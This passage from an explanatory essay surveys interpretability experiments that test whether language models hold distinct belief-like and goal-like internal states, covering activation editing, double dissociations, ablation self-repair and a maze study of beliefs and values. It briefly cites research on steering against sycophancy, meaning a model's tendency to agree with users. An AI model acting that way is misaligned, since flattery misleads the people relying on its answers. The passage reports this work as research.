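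| The bridge is closed | Send the lorry to the tunnel | Send the crew to the bridge | No |

A researcher replaces the value of the belief-like state with its value from a run with a different bulletin. If the state is a belief, the model's action changes under both goals, in opposite directions. A vector that only made the word "bridge" less likely would steer both the lorry and the crew away from the bridge. Editing the goal-like state should change the model's action but not its factual answer.

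The test also needs a choice that the belief edit should not change. The researcher can tell the model that the bridge will be open next Monday and closed next Tuesday, then ask which day suits the job. A model with lorries to send should prefer Monday, and one with a film crew should prefer Tuesday, whatever it believes about the bridge today. She should also include a job unrelated to the bridge, such as adding up fuel receipts, to check that neither edit simply damages the model.

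| What the edit changed | Factual answer about today | Today's action | Monday or Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief only | Changes | Changes under both goals, in opposite directions | Stays the same |
| A goal only | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| One state doing both jobs | Changes | Depends on how the two changes combine | Changes |
| A push towards one word | Usually stays the same | Shifts the same way under both goals | Usually stays the same |

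The clearest evidence that beliefs and drives are not distinct would be an edit fitted only to the system's factual answers that also changed its preferred day in new cases. If an edit fitted to the preferred day changed the factual answers equally well, and deleting either state removed both abilities, a single state would be the better explanation. Failing to find two separate edits would be weaker evidence, since the search might have missed them.

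Two distinct states can also influence each other. People sometimes believe what they want to be true, and a goal edit might similarly change the system's factual answer by changing its belief-like state. To check, the researcher can repeat the goal edit while holding the belief-like state at its original value. If the factual answer returns to normal, there are two states and one affects the other.

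Fear affects how a model handles new evidence, so if we edit fear, only the model's answers about facts it had settled before the edit should stay the same.

### Testing the method on known cases

A useful first step is to try the method on a system known to represent beliefs and desires separately. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where people are going and has separate channels for their beliefs and desires. When the researchers replaced a person's desire to attend class with a desire for food and held the belief channel fixed, the predictions shifted towards places that serve food. The designers built in this separation, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. But a method that failed to detect the separation in this model would be of little use on a language model.

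Ordinary language models contain some separable functions. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models a rule for assigning objects to recipients by colour, then asked for either the colour or the recipient. Editing one part of the activations changed the conclusion the model drew from the rule, while a different part controlled the colour it reported. This is a double dissociation between reasoning with a value and reporting it. In the bridge experiment, too, a factual answer may come from a different state than the one that guides the route, so the researcher should include questions that require the model to reason from the fact as well as questions that ask for it.

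Edits aimed at a drive can also change a model's factual answers. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against a model's tendency to agree with users also reduced its agreement with factual statements by 20 per cent. The paper suggests that the steering may have partly triggered refusals, in which case the model would not have lost any knowledge. Asking the same question in several formats, including some where the right answer is to disagree, would help to show whether the model had lost knowledge or was refusing to answer.

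Another safeguard is to use choices in which no answer is wrong. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studied models choosing between equally valid numbers, so a change in their choice could not come from a change in which number was correct. After the steering stopped, the altered activations still affected whether a 7 or a 5 followed a 1. But a leaning towards one digit is much less than a goal, and the paper does not conclude that the mechanism serves only preference.

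### What a double dissociation can't show

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut reported a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words in a network that had no separate modules for them. The network read 40 words by converting spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. Damage to the connections from spelling mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the "clean-up" connections, which corrected errors in meaning, mainly impaired concrete words. Patients show both patterns. One read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words, and another read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

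*Commentary on Thomas* explains why this happened. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up connections and relied less on the direct ones. Every word used both sets, but to different extents. Bullinaria thinks the remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules".

This criticism weakens a claim about roles less than a claim about modules, because a belief and a goal could share a layer, and even many of the same neurons, and still be different kinds of state. The more serious problem is that two things of the same kind can also dissociate. Concrete and abstract words do, though both are words, and a belief about the bridge and a belief about the weather surely would too. A double dissociation therefore shows at most that there are two states. To find out whether they are of different kinds, the researcher needs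 to edit many beliefs and many goals and compare the patterns of effects. Edits to beliefs should produce the pattern in the first row of the second table, whatever the beliefs are about, and edits to goals should produce the one in the second row.

Some double dissociations arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Damaging such a network often enough will produce a few cases that look like KT and a few that look like WB. A researcher who tries thousands of directions in a language model faces the same risk unless she tests her chosen edits on new cases.

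Bullinaria found that small networks are especially prone to these accidental double dissociations because a single unit can make a large difference to the output. As he made his networks larger, the double dissociations became single ones. Large language models may still be prone to them, because in one experiment described below, one or two neurons in models with 7 to 9 billion weights were responsible for more than half of the effect on true-or-false judgements.

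A single resource can also produce opposite deficits if two tasks depend on it in different ways. A mild loss might hurt one task more, while a severe loss might hurt the other more. To rule this out, the researcher can make each edit at several strengths and plot accuracy on factual questions against consistency in choosing the preferred day. If both abilities depended on one resource, the points from both kinds of edit would lie on a single curve.

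*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaging a model's attention components caused different patterns of language problems from damaging its feed-forward components (multilayer perceptrons). *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for damage that would imitate two human language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Across 13 comparisons, the damage for the two disorders shared 517 attention heads (the units within attention components), about three times the 165 expected by chance. Different symptoms can therefore come from damage to heavily overlapping sets of parts.

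Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case has to be judged alongside other evidence. This objection applies less to the bridge experiment than to a bare comparison of two tasks, because the experiment includes predictions about how each edit will interact with goals and facts. But its conclusion still depends on those predictions, and the dissociation is one part of the evidence for it.

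### When the network compensates

Deleting a state to see what changes can also mislead, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is common but imperfect, usually leaving a small change in the output.

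Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the name-completion task described earlier. Three attention heads normally help the model produce the correct name. Removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of that name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

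Removing a backup head may have little effect while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each head in the intact model and again after removing the main three, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

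Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. In their account, some components push against the main signal all the time, and deleting the signal merely releases this counterweight. They asked four models whether factual statements were true and varied the strength of the main signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). A component's contribution to the correct judgement followed a straight line:

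*E*(λ) = *own* + *γ*λ

A component with *own* = 1 and *γ* = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 when the signal is normal, so it opposes the correct answer. It contributes 1 when the signal is absent and 4 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who only deleted the signal would see the change from −2 to 1 and might think a backup had compensated for the loss.

Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted the contributions at strengths the team had not used to fit them. This supports the counterweight account for true-or-false judgements. However, the team chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold more widely. Three of the ten heads the team could test in GPT-2 small did not follow the rule, so some true backups may also exist.

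Either kind of compensation could spoil the bridge experiment. If the researcher deleted the belief and a backup replaced it, the routes would barely change, and she might conclude that the model had never used the belief. If deleting the goal released a counterweight that affected true-or-false answers, she might conclude that belief and goal were one state. Copying in another natural value is safer than deletion, and so is making the edit at several strengths within the model's normal range. She should also repeat the experiment with any backups disabled. Hu and colleagues describe a study of movement planning in mice that used the same logic. When the experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move.

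The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that probes tend to work best in layers where a representation has fully formed, while steering tends to work best earlier, before the output word is determined, though late steering worked best in one of the three models tested. A failed edit at a probe's best layer is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the state.

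### Beliefs, values and moves in a maze

In October 2026 Okcu and colleagues tried to measure a model's beliefs and values separately. They used GPT-OSS-20B and a 9-by-9 version of the key-and-door maze described earlier. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs through the maze, and compared the moves the model made after reasoning in writing with those it made when forced to answer at once.

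Probes estimated the model's beliefs about its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices, estimated the model's values. This method computed a value for each state from the activations associated with it, then adjusted the computation to make the model's actual moves as likely as possible.

They then calculated regret, the average value the model lost by its choice, and split it into two parts. The belief-action gap is the loss from not taking the best move given the estimated belief. The value of perfect information is how much better than that move the model could do if it learned the true state before choosing. In an example the team constructed, moving right has an average value of 2.47, moving up has 3.95, and learning the state first would give 5.34. If the model moves right, the belief-action gap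 is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48 and the value of perfect information is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39, so its total regret is 2.87.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Probe finds the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Value model predicts the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

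At face value, the model's moves fitted its beliefs better after reasoning, even though the beliefs had become vaguer. The gap also shrank, from 0.316 to 0.199, on the 762 decisions in states held out of the probes' training (the last two rows).

The measurements give that interpretation little support. The location probe beat chance, which was about 2.6 per cent. It was within one square of the right place 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning, but only 60.8 per cent after. The model could still read its position from the maze, though, so the uncertainty may be in the probe rather than the model. A vaguer probe would tend to raise the value of perfect information even if the model represented its position exactly. In 15 states, the model always reported neighbouring walls correctly, while the probes made mistakes.

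The value model's accuracy before reasoning was 29.2 per cent, barely better than picking one of the four possible moves at random. The team also inferred the values from the same kind of choices that the values were supposed to explain. Values that fit a model's moves more closely will make those moves look more sensible, so the smaller gap may partly reflect the better fit after reasoning. And because the team fitted values separately for the two conditions, 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale. The gap could have grown, so the analysis isn't viciously circular, but it can't show that the model has a value state separate from its beliefs. To show that, the team should infer the values from other choices, such as the choice between Monday and Tuesday, and test whether they predict moves in the maze.

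Some other findings depend less on these estimates. The team followed the model's preferred move through its written reasoning and recorded 682 changes of preference. Only 14 of these coincided with a change in the correctness of any of the model's six reports about the current state. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved into it anyway. These results suggest that preferred actions can change while reported beliefs do not, which is one half of a dissociation. However, the reports came from separate runs, so the model may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

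The team's edits gave little control over the model's actions. Steering with a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing a small subspace never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 words or so of reasoning produced it in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Adding a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct made the model switch to it in at least 62.5 per cent of cases, even when it had been very confident. The edits' weak results don't count against a distinction between beliefs and drives, because the edits targeted the choice of move, not a belief or a value.

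### Grouping states before naming them

All these designs start by looking for a belief and a goal. A researcher could instead name the states last, which would give her a better chance of finding a different division. She would first collect many internal states without using psychological labels, for example with sparse autoencoders. For each state, she would record which inputs change it and which outputs change when she edits it. She would then group the states with similar causes and effects.

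Comparisons of how states respond to inputs have to account for what each state is about. A belief about a bridge responds to bulletins and a belief about rain responds to forecasts, so a simple comparison would put the two beliefs in different groups. To avoid this, the researcher can first identify the proposition each state is about, which doesn't require knowing whether the state is a belief or a drive. The researcher can then test how the state responds to evidence for that proposition, to an instruction to make it true, or to a story in which it is true.

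| State | What changes it | What changes when she edits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the bridge is closed | Answers about the bridge, and actions under several goals |
| 2 | Evidence that it is raining | Answers about the weather, and actions under several goals |
| 3 | Instructions to keep the bridge open | Choices between outcomes, but not factual answers |
| 4 | Any unexpected news | How much weight the next piece of news receives |

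In this invented example, the first two states would form a group that matches belief, and the third matches a goal. The fourth looks a little like fear, but "alarm at anything unexpected" describes it better. The choice of inputs can still bias the result. If the researcher varied only evidence and instructions, she would probably find one group for each, so she should also vary the speaker, the tense, the topic and other things with no obvious connection to belief or desire.

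Suppose a researcher sorts a model's internal states into groups using half of her tasks. Knowing a state's group should then help her predict what editing that state will do in the other half. She can compare these predictions with ones based on the labels "belief", "goal" and "fear". If the labels predict as well as the groups do, that is good evidence for using them. If the states vary smoothly and no grouping helps much, the model may not have distinct kinds of state. She should also repeat the work on other models, comparing the states' causes and effects, because the directions that encode the states will differ between models.

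None of the experiments described so far follows this whole route. Okcu and colleagues did part of it when they sorted the sentences of the model's reasoning into 12 groups by the similarity of their activations, without using labels. The groups matched poorly with labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the maze or solving the problem (0.131 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Four groups were more common when the model changed its preferred move, whether for better or worse. The team suggests that these states reflect revising a decision, which is neither a belief about the maze nor a goal. But the team grouped sentences by their activations rather than by their causes and effects, and studied only one model on one task.

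Ahmad and colleagues sorted components into counterweights and "relays", which pass the main signal on, according to how each responded to a change in that signal. Neither name comes from psychology. But their sorting covered only true-or-false judgements, so it can't show whether beliefs and goals fall into separate groups.

### States that fit neither category

Researchers have split familiar psychological categories before. In the 1950s a patient known as H.M. lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery, but he still got better at tracing a star in a mirror from day to day, without remembering having done it before. Psychologists now treat memory for events and memory for skills as different kinds. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge similarly divides desire into "wanting" and "liking". Rats without dopamine in certain parts of the brain lose wanting, so they stop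 seeking food and will starve beside it. They keep liking, and still lick their lips when someone puts sugar water in their mouths. Wanting can also increase without liking, as when people with an addiction crave a drug more strongly but enjoy it no more.

If a model's drives split in this way, one edit would change what it chose without changing how favourably it responded to the result, and another would do the reverse. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* offers a hint of such a split, although it used only one kind of edit. Each model wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then had it reprocess the text while they added a pleasant or unpleasant vector only during the passages about one zone. After they stopped adding the vector, five of the seven models tended to favour a zone paired with the pleasant vector and avoid one paired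 with the unpleasant vector. But when one of those five, OLMo-2-32B, could steer itself, it did not seek out the pleasant vector, although it regularly removed the unpleasant one.

It is also unclear whether the hidden state is a drive. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and the models' predictions about which zone a third person would choose shifted just as much, even though that person had been to neither. The state seems to work like information that the zone is good, which any chooser could use. A researcher could test this by giving the model a reason to want the worse zone, such as finding a setting for a horror film. If the state is belief-like, the unpleasant vector should make its zone more attractive, but if the state simply pulls the model towards or away from a zone, the model should still avoid it.

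Belief may belong to a larger category. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues found that models track what a character believes in much the same way as what a painting shows, what was true yesterday or what might have been. An edit trained on one of these contexts largely controlled the others, and belief did not stand out from the rest. A researcher who looked only for belief would have missed this pattern. The finding concerns beliefs that a text attributes to people, so the model's own beliefs could still be a separate kind.

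Eliminativists expect belief and desire to disappear from science. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for example, argue that the two belong to a crude folk theory that neuroscience may replace. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made a more specific argument around 1990, using a small network that judged 16 statements such as "dogs have fur". The same weights stored all 16, so no part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur. They said people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states, any one of which can cause an action while the others do nothing. If human memory works like the network, people have no beliefs in that sense.

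The bridge experiment bears on this argument. If a researcher can change what a model believes about the bridge, and every action that depends on that belief, without changing its other beliefs, then the model has a separate state for that proposition while it is running. The state can be separate even if it is spread over thousands of neurons. The weights might still store everything together, and one reason to suspect this is that the Eiffel Tower edit did not carry over to a differently worded question.

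Chalmers accepts that belief and desire may be poor categories for AI systems, but he doubts that anyone can explain such systems without something close to goals and models of the world. He proposes refining the categories as research continues. His "generalised propositional attitudes" could include attitudes with no everyday name, and contents that no sentence expresses well, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. He also cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "belief*", a redesigned notion of belief that avoids questions about consciousness.

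A researcher who redesigns the categories risks defining one to fit whatever she has just found. She could call the hidden state in the zone experiment an "appraisal", meaning a state that changes with evidence about how good something is and makes any chooser more likely to pick it. The word would be worth adopting if it led to correct predictions that "belief" and "goal" did not. One such prediction might be that editing the state would change the model's advice to a stranger but not its answers about what the zone contains.
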